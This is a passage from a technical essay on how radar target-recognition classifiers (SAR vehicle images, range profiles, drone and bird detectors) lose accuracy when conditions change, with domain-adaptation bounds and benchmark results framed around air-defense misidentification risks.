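ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ*.

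Here S (for "source") stands for the old conditions and T (for "target") for the new ones. Engineers want to know ε_T(h), the error rate in the new conditions, and they can measure ε_S(h), the error rate in the old ones.

The term d(S, T) measures how much the two sets of conditions differ, using the family of classifiers from which the engineers chose h. Any two classifiers in the family disagree about some fraction of tracks in the old conditions and some fraction in the new. d(S, T) is twice the largest change in that fraction for any pair. Calculating it requires tracks from both conditions but no true labels.

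The last term, λ*, is the smallest sum of errors under the old and new conditions that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is large if the same measurements now indicate a different target class, because no classifier can then be right under both conditions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The rate of disagreement in the new conditions is at most the rate in the old ones plus ½·d(S, T). In the old conditions, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

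Suppose a classifier has a measured error rate of 1 percent in peacetime. Two classifiers in its family disagree on 2 percent of peacetime tracks and 30 percent of wartime tracks, and no other pair's disagreement rate changes more. Half the distance d is therefore 0.28. If λ* is 0.02, the wartime error rate is at most 0.01 + 0.28 + 0.02, or 31 percent. This bound is valid but too loose for anyone who needs an error rate of one in 100,000. Engineers also couldn't have computed it before the war, because d requires wartime tracks and λ* requires their true labels as well.

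The formula doesn't guarantee low error for rules either. A small family, such as rules with four adjustable thresholds, contains fewer pairs that could disagree, which tends to make d smaller. But it may also contain no rule that works well in both conditions, which makes λ* larger. If the family is a single fixed rule, d is zero because a rule never disagrees with itself, but λ* includes the rule's error in the new conditions, which is what the engineers were trying to bound.

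For some changes in conditions, the old data cannot support any guarantee about how a classifier will perform. Zhao proves this for inputs that never occur in the old conditions but do occur in the new ones. For example, a new drone's tracks might resemble nothing in the training set. The drone could be friendly or hostile, and the training data would be identical in both cases, so any label the classifier gives it would be wrong in one of them.

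Engineers who write rules have an advantage in foreseeing and bounding failures because they can use knowledge that isn't in the data. They may know from physics that a certain type of jet can't climb above a certain altitude, even if nobody has tested it in flight. But Safeguard's designers also used good knowledge about which objects fly at the edge of space, and it stopped being true when the logic moved to Patriot.

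### Whether a good test score carries over

A bound covers the worst case, but most changes in conditions are less severe, so engineers might settle for a prediction that is usually right. If conditions don't change, a classifier's error on a large enough sample is close to its true error. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain that this no longer holds once the data in use follow a different distribution from the sample. They add that researchers haven't settled on the best way to detect such a shift in complex real-world data, so a crew may not know that the measured error no longer applies.

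Some evidence suggests that a model's accuracy in new conditions can be predicted before use. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy in familiar conditions against their accuracy in new ones. The points often fell close to a straight line, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how researchers fit such a line to a set of models, check how closely the points follow it, and use it to estimate another model's accuracy in new conditions from its accuracy in familiar ones.

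Where the pattern holds, it is a good reason to prefer the classifier with the better test score, but it doesn't show how much accuracy either one will lose. Estimating that requires fitting the line to labelled examples from the new conditions, and there are none before a war. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure to plot. *Data Curation Matters* notes that accuracy can be too insensitive when classes are unbalanced, so it also compares a score that gives each class equal weight. The imbalance would matter a great deal with nine missiles among 41,000 flights.

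Accuracy in familiar conditions doesn't always predict accuracy in new ones. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data from several sources in which each source's mix of labels changed between training and use. It measured accuracy on the worst-served group of cases, which is closer to what an air-defense commander should worry about than average accuracy. Across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, worst-group accuracy in familiar conditions didn't reliably predict worst-group accuracy in new ones. The size of the shift predicted it much better. Five runs are few, and their familiar scores may have been too similar to reveal a pattern. Still, the result suggests that a commander would learn more from finding out how far conditions have changed than from a more precise laboratory score.

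Once a war has started, engineers have tracks from the new conditions but no true labels, and the classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute for them. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes adding a second model, trained on a very broad range of data, so that the performance estimate doesn't depend only on the model whose predictions the shift has biased. This would help an air-defense battery only if the second model could interpret radar tracks from the new conditions.

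## How much classifiers of radar images lose when conditions change

Engineers can measure how much accuracy a classifier loses in new conditions only if they have labelled examples from those conditions. Armed forces rarely publish such examples from their air-defense radars, and public radar images of aircraft are scarce. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists one set with 144 images of two aircraft and another with about 3,000 images of six types of civil aircraft at three airports.

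The best public evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar images of ground vehicles, taken from aircraft and drones. The teams that collected these images know every true label and deliberately varied the conditions, and several groups have since run the same tests. But a jet in flight mostly lacks the surrounding ground that a truck has, so an air-defense classifier probably won't lose exactly as much accuracy, though it is more likely to fail in the same ways.

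### Two collections of vehicle images

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is an American collection of radar images from the 1990s. It covers ten types of military vehicle, mostly at one grassy site. According to Liu and colleagues, more than half of the studies in the field still use it. In the standard test, a network is trained on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's viewing angle below the horizontal) of 17° and tested on images taken at 15°. Modern networks get about 99 percent right, but the training and test conditions are nearly the same.

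Extended tests on MSTAR use larger changes of angle, other versions of a vehicle, or partly hidden vehicles. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), a survey of work on MSTAR, reports more than 33 kinds of extended test. Because the tests vary so much, results from different papers are often hard to compare.

ATRNet-STAR is a newer collection, which Liu and colleagues built at China's National University of Defense Technology to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, at four depression angles and in two frequency bands, and it comes with official splits into training and test images. The standard split is random. Each extended split changes one condition. Here is how ConvNeXt, a modern image network, did on them:

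| Split | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | random 70% | the other 30% | 96.0% |
| Frequency band | X band | Ku band | 88.4% |
| Polarization | one orientation of the radio waves | three others | 83.1% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Azimuth (direction around the vehicle) | 0° to 60° | the other 300° | 21.1% |
| Scene | sandstone and bare soil | city, factory and woodland | 16.5% |

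Random guessing would score 2.5 percent. Changing the radar's settings lowered this network's accuracy by 8 to 13 percentage points, while changing the geometry or the surroundings lowered it by 53 to 80. Part of each loss may come from having less training data. The scene split has 19,584 training images, compared with 68,091 in the standard split. But ConvNeXt scored 81.6 percent on a separate standard test with 50 vehicle types and about 18,000 training images, so a smaller training set can't explain most of a fall to 16.5 percent.

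### Recognition with the vehicle removed

A network can score high without recognizing vehicles if it learns something else in the image that differs between the classes. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this by setting a square of pixels over each vehicle to zero and training a ConvNeXt network on what was left. On MSTAR, the square covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128-by-128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network classified 73.3 percent of the vehicles correctly from that frame.

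Shaya also did the reverse, blanking everything outside the square, and repeated both tests on ATRNet-STAR:

| What the network saw | MSTAR, standard | ATRNet-STAR, standard | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
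| Position of the square only | – | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Several precautions make it unlikely that the masking caused these results. The square was the same size in every image of a test, so it couldn't reveal the vehicle's size. In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are off-center and the square follows them, so its position might have revealed the class. Shaya therefore trained a network on only a map of which pixels were hidden, and it did little better than guessing. Shaya also set each image's contrast from the visible pixels alone, so a bright vehicle couldn't change how the ground around it looked. Training and test images had the same masking, and each result is an average over three training runs.

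A network can identify a tank from a strip of grass, possibly because vehicles of one type stood in the same place for most of their images and the network learned the place. The collection details that might settle this for MSTAR are not public. For ATRNet-STAR, the random split probably contributes. Shaya warns that images of the same vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some of them in training and others in the test, along with their surroundings. The standard scores therefore probably overstate performance even in familiar conditions.

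Shaya cites work from 2004 and 2005 in which Schumacher and colleagues found that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting the ground shared by training and test images. Those methods predate modern networks, so the weakness isn't specific to deep learning. Shaya also found that a collection built to be more varied allows the same shortcut.

### A new scene

The network's accuracy fell from 96.8 percent on the training scenes of sandstone and bare soil to 22.8 percent on new scenes of the city, factory and woodland. From the background alone, the network had classified targets with 75.6 percent accuracy in the training scenes, but the background was almost useless in the new ones. Hiding it raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 percent.

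The table doesn't support attributing the whole failure to the background. The network given only the vehicle also fell, from 94.7 percent to 30.8 percent, a loss of 64 points compared with 74 for the network given the whole image.

In the "vehicle only" images, roughly two-thirds of the visible area was still ground, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the median box around a vehicle was 45 by 45 pixels. A tighter mask might have removed more of the loss. Some of it would probably remain, because a new scene also changes the vehicle's own signature, and a mask cannot restore echoes that a building blocked. Liu and colleagues show that factory buildings cast radar shadows over vehicles and that nearby trees add echoes on top of them.

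### A new viewing angle

Air-defense radars also see targets from angles that the training data didn't cover. Shaya measured how much worse networks classify vehicles at new depression angles when the amount of training data is fixed. Shaya trained each network on 230 images per vehicle type, divided equally among one, two or three of the four available angles, and tested it at every angle left out. This gave 14 sets of training angles and 28 combinations of training set and test angle.

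Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. Mean accuracy was 57 percent at a gap of 15°, 39 percent at 30° and 26 percent at 45°. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent when tested at that angle.

Training at more angles didn't improve accuracy when the gap between training and test angles stayed the same. With a 15° gap, mean accuracy was 57.9 percent with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56.3 with three. In a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0 percent, and training at both 30° and 60° gave 71.3. Training at both 15° and 30° gave only 63.9 percent, because half the images came from an angle that was less useful for this test.

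Training at more angles still helps because it narrows the gaps between training and test angles. A network trained only at 15° scored 22.4 percent at 60°, while one trained at 15° and 45° scored 38.6 percent. Shaya used little training data and didn't test whether extra angles help when there is plenty of data at each.

Steep angles were the hardest to reach, with no network scoring above 41.6 percent at 60°. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the strongest reflections all change fastest at steep angles. Layover occurs because a vehicle's roof is closer to the radar than its base, so its echo returns early and the image shows it shifted toward the radar. For a point at height h and a depression angle θ, simple geometry on flat ground gives

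shadow length = h / tan θ,

layover shift = h · tan θ.

At 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, a truck 3 meters high casts shadows of 11.2, 5.2, 3.0 and 1.7 meters, and layover shifts its roof by 0.8, 1.7, 3.0 and 5.2 meters. Layover therefore fits Shaya's explanation, but shadows don't, since they change fastest at shallow angles. If shadows mattered most, the step from 15° to 30° should have caused the largest loss. It caused a smaller loss than the step from 45° to 60°, which suggests that layover and reflections matter more.

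Liu and colleagues used more than twice as many training images as Shaya and found a similar decline. Their ConvNeXt, trained at 15°, scored 63.2 percent at 30°, 45.1 at 45° and 21.3 at 60°, compared with Shaya's 54.6, 41.0 and 22.4. The extra images improved accuracy at 30° and 45° but not at 60°.

Changing the azimuth, or direction around the vehicle, has a less regular effect. After training on azimuths from 0° to 60°, ConvNeXt scored 26.2, 13.5, 19.9, 10.6 and 36.6 percent on the next five 60° sectors. It scored higher on the sector opposite the training views (180° to 240°) than on either sector beside it. The vehicle's symmetry may be the reason. If azimuth is measured from the vehicle's nose, the last sector is the mirror image of the training views, and the opposite sector shows the same outline from behind. The number of degrees between a view and the training views would then be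 the wrong measure of how unfamiliar that view is.

### A gap in the library

A real library of reference images usually covers the common types well and lacks angles for only a few others, for example because an ally has just introduced a new aircraft. Shaya simulated this by providing images of 30 vehicle types at both angles A and B, but images of another ten types only at A, then testing at B. Shaya rotated the types so that each was among the ten at some point, and gave every type the same total number of images.

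| Training angle A → test angle B | No type has images at B | Missing types, when the others have them | Types that have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Filling in the library for 30 types made the other ten harder to recognize. At the 45° gap, accuracy on those ten fell by more than half, and in the worst run it was 2.7 percent, about the level of guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the network learned to treat the look of angle B as evidence for the types it had seen at B. The errors at the 45° gap fit this explanation. The network labelled 89.5 percent of the images of the ten types as one of the 30 well-covered types, and only 9.0 percent correctly. About 98 percent of its mistakes therefore named a well-covered type, compared with the 77 percent expected if wrong guesses were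 spread evenly over the other 39 types.

For air defense, this is probably the most worrying of Shaya's results. If engineers update the network with many new signatures of enemy missiles at steep angles but none of a friendly jet at those angles, the network could become more likely to call that jet a missile. Its accuracy on missiles would improve, so the engineers might think the update had worked. Shaya describes such mistakes as confident, but the published results give only the network's labels, not its confidence in them.

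### Whether a regular loss is a form of predictability

Shaya's angle results are a partial answer to ARI's objection that learned classifiers fail unpredictably and without warning, because mean accuracy fell with each 15° added to the gap in viewing angle. A radar operator usually knows the viewing angle and can find out which angles the library covers. A commander could therefore know before an engagement that the classifier is weak at angles far from those in the library, without understanding its weights.

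At a 15° gap, however, individual results ranged from 36.7 to 72.5 percent, so a forecast of 57 percent could be off by 20 points. Forecasts improve considerably when engineers know both angles rather than only the gap between them. In all four cases where the test angle was 60° and the nearest training angle was 45°, accuracy was between 36.7 and 41.6 percent. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but engineers could forecast it only because they had labelled images at 60°, and they would have no such images for a truly new condition.

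The difference between two scenes, such as a factory and sand, can't be measured on a scale as a change in angle can, so there is no curve from which to forecast accuracy on a new scene. Accuracy on the standard test doesn't predict it either. Across the ten classifiers in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, standard accuracy has a correlation of about 0.80 with accuracy at new depression angles, about 0.02 with accuracy on new scenes, and about −0.28 with accuracy at new azimuths. Ten classifiers are few, but choosing among them by standard accuracy would have worked well if the depression angle changed and no better than choosing at random if the scene did. HDANet, a network that also learns to outline the target, ranked fifth on the standard test and first on new scenes, with 33.6 percent accuracy.

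Shaya proposes a simple rule based on the regularity. For each type the target could be, the system computes the angle to the nearest library image, and it passes the case to an analyst if any of these gaps is large. Checking only the type that the network predicted would usually find no gap, because the network tends to predict well-covered types. But checking every type could send too many cases to analysts. In the partial-library experiment, ten of the 40 types had a gap at the test angle, so the rule would have sent every image at that angle to an analyst, including images of the 30 types that the network classified fairly well. An air-defense crew with a minute to decide could not work that way unless other evidence had already narrowed the candidates.

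This gives a commander a predictable error rate. A short rule is more predictable, because an engineer can say in advance which particular tracks it will mislabel. Even the error rate depends on the whole library, since accuracy at the same 45° gap was 22.4 percent in one case and 9.0 percent in the other.

### Pre-training on radar images

Networks such as ConvNeXt usually start from weights trained on ordinary photographs. An obvious remedy is to pre-train them on radar images instead. SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network pre-trained for reuse in many tasks), learned from about 180,000 unlabelled radar images by filling in hidden parts. *SARATR-X* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports "high performance and generalizability".

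Shaya's later experiments are less encouraging. SARATR-X matched ConvNeXt on whole images in the standard tests but did better when the vehicle was removed, by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 on ATRNet-STAR, because it had learned more about the ground. On new scenes it scored 16.8 percent, or 26.1 percent when it was shown only the vehicle. Shaya suspects that training a network to fill in hidden patches of an image teaches it to model terrain, but hasn't tested this.

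SARATR-X's accuracy on new scenes depends on who trains it. Liu and colleagues got 19.5 percent, and Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, got 21.6 percent. Shaya found SARATR-X less accurate than ConvNeXt on new scenes, while Liu and colleagues found it more accurate, so the ranking of the two means little. SARATR-X misclassified at least 78 percent of the vehicles in all three tests.

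Inkawhich instead started from DINOv2, a network pre-trained on photographs, and trained it further on unlabelled radar images. DINOv2 learns by giving matching descriptions to different crops and distortions of the same picture. Inkawhich trained one version on about 110,000 radar images from other collections, and another on those images plus the 68,091 training images of ATRNet-STAR's standard split, without their labels. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, later built on the same idea with about 367,000 images and also required the description of each small patch to stay the same under simulated speckle, the grainy interference pattern in radar images.

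| Network | Saw unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images | New scenes | New depression angles | New azimuths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X, as Inkawhich trained it | no | 21.6% | 45.1% | 28.7% |
| Inkawhich, first version | no | 27.1% | 44.1% | 36.6% |
| Inkawhich, second version | yes | 47.6% | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | yes | 48.3% | 71.3% | 77.2% |

The gains in the last two rows are the largest on these tests, but both networks had already been trained on most of the test images, though without the labels. This is because the training part of the standard split is a random 70 percent of the same images that the extended splits divide differently, so it should contain about 70 percent of every extended test set. Inkawhich acknowledges this and defends the test as a case in which developers adapt a model to the particular images they need to label. Wu and colleagues state that they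 kept test images out of pre-training, but their list of data includes all 68,091 images.

Inkawhich's two versions used the same method for the final training, so the difference between their scores shows the benefit of the unlabelled images. It was about 20 points on new scenes and new depression angles, and 29 on new azimuths. This could be valuable in a long war, because a force could record radar returns in the new conditions and adapt its classifier before anyone had identified them. It would not help in the first days, which is when Patriot shot down the Tornado. The version without those images is a fairer guide to a first encounter. It beat SARATR-X by 5.5 points on new scenes and 7.9 on new azimuths, but scored a point lower on new depression angles.

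The effect of Wu and colleagues' speckle requirement is less clear. It raised accuracy on the 50-type standard test from 94.0 to 96.7 percent, but they don't report accuracy with and without it on the extended tests, and their larger collection of images could also explain the improvement over Inkawhich's results. Their network was still only 35.0 percent accurate in woodland.

*SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as SARATR-X, changes what the model learns to fill in. It argues that reproducing raw pixels wastes effort on speckle, which differs every time a radar images the same scene. The new model predicts edges and contrasts at six scales instead. This raised the score on the 50-type standard test from 85.2 percent to as much as 98.4 percent. Wu and colleagues list no extended results for it, and standard scores track scores on new scenes poorly, so the improvement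 there could be large or nil.

### Smaller remedies and simulated images

Other methods try to make a network focus on the target or build knowledge of physics into it. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that penalizing reliance on the background raised accuracy on MSTAR at a 30° depression angle from 96.4 to 98.4 percent. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) reports that its method beat rival methods by 3.0 points when the depression angle changes and by 3.5 points when the target type varies.

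These gains are real, but they come on a test that was already nearly solved, and they are hard to compare across papers. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) describes a network that learns to outline the target as well as name it, and reports 94.0 percent accuracy at 30°. That is lower than the accuracy of the unimproved network in the other paper, presumably because the two papers set up the test differently.

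*Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) presents a way to separate vehicles from clutter in the ATRNet-STAR dataset. It measures how well the network outlines the vehicles but leaves open how much this would help classify them.

Simulated images could fill gaps in a target library, so that no one has to fly a radar past every target at every angle. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that networks trained on synthetic images generalize poorly to real ones, partly because simulators simplify the physics, and proposes combining two simulators that work on different principles. In Inkawhich's tests, accuracy depended heavily on the network. With training only on synthetic images of the ten MSTAR vehicles, SARATR-X labelled 89 percent of real images correctly when Inkawhich adjusted all its weights.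 The standard DINOv2, used without any adjustment, labelled 21 percent correctly because it grouped the images by whether they were real or synthetic instead of by vehicle.

### Older recognizers under the same changes

Judging learned classifiers fairly requires figures for rule-based ones. Hardly anyone recognizes targets in radar images with written rules like Patriot's, so the nearest equivalents are templates and physical models. One common model describes a vehicle as a list of scattering centers, which are the corners, edges and plates that return the strongest echoes. The list gives the position, strength, length and orientation of each. A program extracts such a list from the image, pairs its entries with those of each stored vehicle, and picks the best match. An engineer can read the list and see which parts failed to match.

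These methods lose accuracy too. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016), which tests template filters among other methods, states that images at a changed depression angle are well known to be harder to classify. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf survey both these methods and neural networks, but the tests on MSTAR vary, which limits direct comparison of how much accuracy each loses. The usual depression-angle test on MSTAR also includes only three vehicle types, so random guessing would score 33 percent, compared with 2.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR.

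Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, argue that scattering features are more stable than a network's image features when azimuth or resolution changes. The ATRNet-STAR benchmark partly tests this because it includes LDSF, a learned classifier that uses a graph of scattering centers. On new scenes, LDSF scored 29.7 percent against ConvNeXt's 16.5, so the physical model helped separate the vehicle from its surroundings. LDSF was barely ahead on new azimuths, at 22.5 percent against 21.1, and well behind on new depression angles, at 28.3 against 43.1. It also had a lower score under standard conditions, 88.2 percent.

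LDSF still learns from examples, so it isn't a clean test of the older approach. It also uses the phase of the radar signal, which Liu and colleagues consider more sensitive than brightness alone to changes of angle. All ten classifiers in their benchmark are learned. The images are public, so somebody could now complete the comparison by running a scattering-center matcher with no trained network on the same splits.

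## How classifiers of radar returns, flight tracks and camera images hold up

A radar needs time to build an image because it has to combine echoes collected as the target moves relative to the radar. It can get a range profile much faster, which matters against jets and missiles. But public collections of aircraft profiles are small, and some of the most detailed evidence on how viewing angle affects recognition comes from coastal radar measurements of ships.

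### Why a range profile changes with the viewing angle

The aspect angle α is the target's heading minus the direction from the radar to the target. It is 0° for a ship sailing straight away from the radar and 90° for a ship seen from the side. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles*, estimate how long a ship of length L and width W appears in its profile:

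apparent length = L·|cos α| + W·|sin α|.

The radar profile of a ship 100 meters long and 15 meters wide is 100 meters long from behind, 63 meters at 60° and 15 meters from the side. A short profile may therefore come from a small ship or a large one seen from the side.

The pattern inside the profile changes faster than the profile's length. When a target turns by a small angle δθ, a reflecting point D meters to one side of its center moves toward or away from the radar by about D·δθ. If each slice of the profile is half a meter deep, the bow of a 100-meter ship seen from the side moves into the next slice after a turn of 0.5 / 50 = 0.01 radians, or 0.6°. Brient and colleagues show profiles of one ship that differ noticeably at nearby angles. A fighter's wingtip, 5 meters from the center and seen head-on, needs a turn of nearly 6° to change slices, but the interference between echoes described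 earlier can still make its echo brighten or fade after a turn of a few hundredths of a degree.

### Classifiers that know the angle

In March 2026 the same three researchers tested whether a classifier does better when it receives the aspect angle along with the profile. For *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, they used profiles computed from the MSTAR images of ten military vehicles, and two sets of measured ship profiles in which each individual ship was a class. The first set had 185,000 profiles of 100 ships, many of nearly the same size. The second had about 600,000 profiles of 93 more varied ships. These are the results for networks that used the angle to rescale their intermediate values:

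| Test | No angle | True angle | Estimated angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, one profile | 89.5% | 95.2% | – |
| Similar ships, one profile | 64.3% | 69.4% | 66.6–67.7% |
| Varied ships, one profile | 73.6% | 79.0% | 75.9–77.0% |
| Similar ships, sequence of profiles | 65.3% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Varied ships, sequence of profiles | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.2% |

The team also tried other networks and other ways of supplying the angle. Nearly all of them improved, by about 7 points on average, though one network got slightly worse on the varied ships.

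A radar doesn't measure the aspect angle directly, so the team estimated it with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of a target's position and velocity. Each time a measurement arrives, the filter predicts where the target should be by now and then moves that prediction part of the way toward the measurement. In one dimension,

new estimate = prediction + K·(measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R),

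where P and R are the variances of the errors in the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts 10,000 meters with a standard deviation of 20 meters, and the radar measures 10,050 meters with a standard deviation of 40. Then K is 400 / 2,000 = 0.2, and the new estimate is 10,010 meters. The filter corrects the velocity from the same mismatch. The direction of the velocity gives the heading, the position gives the direction from the radar, and subtracting one from the other gives the aspect angle.

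The paper's abstract gives a median error of 5°, but its detailed results put the median below 3° and the worst tenth of track segments at 11° to 12°. The abstract also says estimated angles preserve most of the gains, which is true for sequences, but with single profiles they preserved only about 40 to 70 percent.

The rise from 65 to 97 percent on the similar ships probably overstates the real improvement. Brient and colleagues warn that the radar saw different ships from different ranges of angles, so the classifier may have used the angle to tell them apart. The gain of about 10 points on the varied ships is more believable because their angles were covered more evenly.

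The angle would be harder to estimate for aircraft. The ship positions came from AIS, the transponder signals that ships use to broadcast their location, and an enemy aircraft won't provide those. An aircraft also doesn't always point in the direction it is moving. A jet flying at 230 meters per second in a crosswind of 30 meters per second points 7° or 8° away from its path over the ground, and it also banks and climbs. Since every ship in the test also appeared in training, the results don't show how well the method works on new targets or with angles missing from the library, which caused large losses in radar images.

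### Interference and noise

An enemy can distort a range profile on purpose. In one common technique, a jammer records short slices of the radar's pulse and sends them back, which fills the profile with false targets. The radar can blank out the contaminated parts of the signal, but the gaps produce copies of the real target.

In *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a computer to add this jamming to measured radar echoes from five types of airliner. They used 21 settings, one without jamming, and trained six networks on 15 of them. The networks classified 88 to 97 percent of the test profiles correctly in those 15 settings and 72 to 89 percent in the other six. Accuracy fell by 13 to 19 percentage points for five existing designs and by 8 for the team's own network.

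That network receives a second input, which shows what a single ideal reflecting point would look like under the same interference. Without this input, its accuracy in the new settings fell from 89.0 to 85.3 percent, so physical knowledge of the jamming explains only part of the network's lead. All the settings used one kind of jamming and differed only in timing. An unfamiliar kind of jamming might reduce accuracy much more.

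In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added noise and up to four kinds of jamming to simulated radar profiles of 12 aircraft types. When the noise had ten times the energy of the target's echo, their network classified about 80 percent of the profiles correctly. Accuracy rose above 90 percent once the noise fell below about three times the echo's energy. When noise and jamming each had ten times the echo's energy, accuracy was about 76 percent.

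Zhao and colleagues trained their network on the same kinds of jamming and the same range of noise that they tested it on, which may be why these scores look impressive next to the losses that Sun and colleagues found. The data differ too much for an exact comparison, but it seems that a network can cope with severe interference it has trained on and still lose a good deal of accuracy under milder interference that is new to it.

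Ordinary weather can also mislead a classifier. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) describes how rain alters range profiles. If the radar recorded one aircraft mostly in rain, a network could learn to recognize the rain instead of the aircraft, much as networks learned to recognize the ground around MSTAR's tanks.

Both jamming studies count any wrong aircraft type as an error, including confusion between an Airbus A319 and an A320, which would hardly matter to a Patriot crew. Neither study measures how often interference leads a classifier to mistake a friendly jet for a missile.

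### Drones, birds and paragliders

A small drone and a bird can be similar in size and speed, so radar engineers often look for the motion of rotors or wings. A rotor blade moves toward the radar and then away from it, which adds small frequency shifts to the echo from the drone's body. Wings do the same, but much more slowly.

Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AirGuard*, trained a network to tell drones from birds by these shifts together with the range profile. All the echoes were simulated. With six types of drone and nine types of bird in training, the network was 99.4 percent accurate. That figure may be too high, because each of the 3,600 echoes appears 66 times with different noise. Unless the team put all copies of an echo in either the training set or the test set, most test echoes also appeared in training.

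The more useful experiment tested a network on drones left out of its training. Trained only on two four-rotor drones, a crow and an eagle, the network recognized two unfamiliar four-rotor drones as drones 99.6 and 91.2 percent of the time. It recognized a six-rotor drone 66.8 percent of the time and a large eight-rotor craft only 4.5 percent of the time, mistaking the latter for a bird in more than 95 percent of cases. When the team added the six-rotor and eight-rotor craft to the training set, accuracy on each rose above 99 percent.

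The eight-rotor craft filled the whole 6-meter width of the range profile, so a rule that nothing 6 meters across is a bird would have shown that it was not one. Engineers can write such a rule without having seen this craft because they know how big birds get. The rule would not help with a pigeon-sized drone, so they would still need the network or something like it.

*BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (Klar, Gifary and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera system that watches for red kites, a protected bird of prey, and stops a wind turbine when one comes too close. Its network sorts small image crops into kites, other birds, aircraft and everything else. It was 98.2 percent accurate on more than 100,000 test images. Non-birds mislabelled as birds made up 1.1 percent of all test images. Since half the images showed no bird, the network mislabelled about 2.2 percent of the non-birds as birds.

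The test site is near an airfield, and from some angles a paraglider has the outline of a bird. Klar and colleagues write that including paraglider images raised the false-positive rate "significantly", but they give no figure. Paragliders are harmless and fairly common, but someone designing a bird detector might not think of them.

The system also follows each object from frame to frame and combines the network's probabilities along the track. Klar and colleagues report that it correctly classifies birds in difficult conditions with more than 99 percent confidence after three or four seconds. As with matching reports from several batteries, combining frames helps much less when they share the same error. A paraglider that looks like a bird in one frame probably looks like one in the next, so combining the frames would increase the system's confidence in the wrong classification.

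BirdRecorder also provides a rare comparison of hand-tuned and learned software on the same images, though for detecting objects rather than classifying them. The older, hand-tuned detector looked for differences between successive frames. Engineers had to retune its roughly ten parameters for different weather, which shows that hand-tuned software can be fragile in changing weather too. They also had to mask out moving treetops and turbines, which left blind spots. The detector found 59.3 percent of the objects, against 62.4 percent for a neural network, and produced many more false detections. The training and test images came from the same project, so the comparison doesn't settle which detector's performance would drop more at a new site.

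Poor images make classification harder in ways that depend on the camera. For the *AVID* benchmark, Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (October 2026) collected 32,040 pairs of visible-light and infrared frames of birds and drones, most of them 8 to 16 pixels across. They degraded the frames in seven ways, such as noise, blur and camera shake, at five levels of severity. They then measured how much simple features of the two classes overlap, rather than testing a trained detector. From this overlap they computed an upper bound on the error of an ideal classifier, assuming bell-shaped distributions and equal numbers of birds and drones.

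The strongest grainy noise raised the bound from 0.148 to 0.375 for visible light, but only from 0.162 to 0.222 for infrared. A bound of 0.5 would mean no separation. Under motion blur, the two cameras were about equal. Duplicating the visible-light features lowered the bound from 0.148 to 0.127 without adding information, so small differences in these bounds mean little, but the effect of noise on visible-light images is much larger.

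### Military tests with new sensors and sites

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described an experiment with a target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

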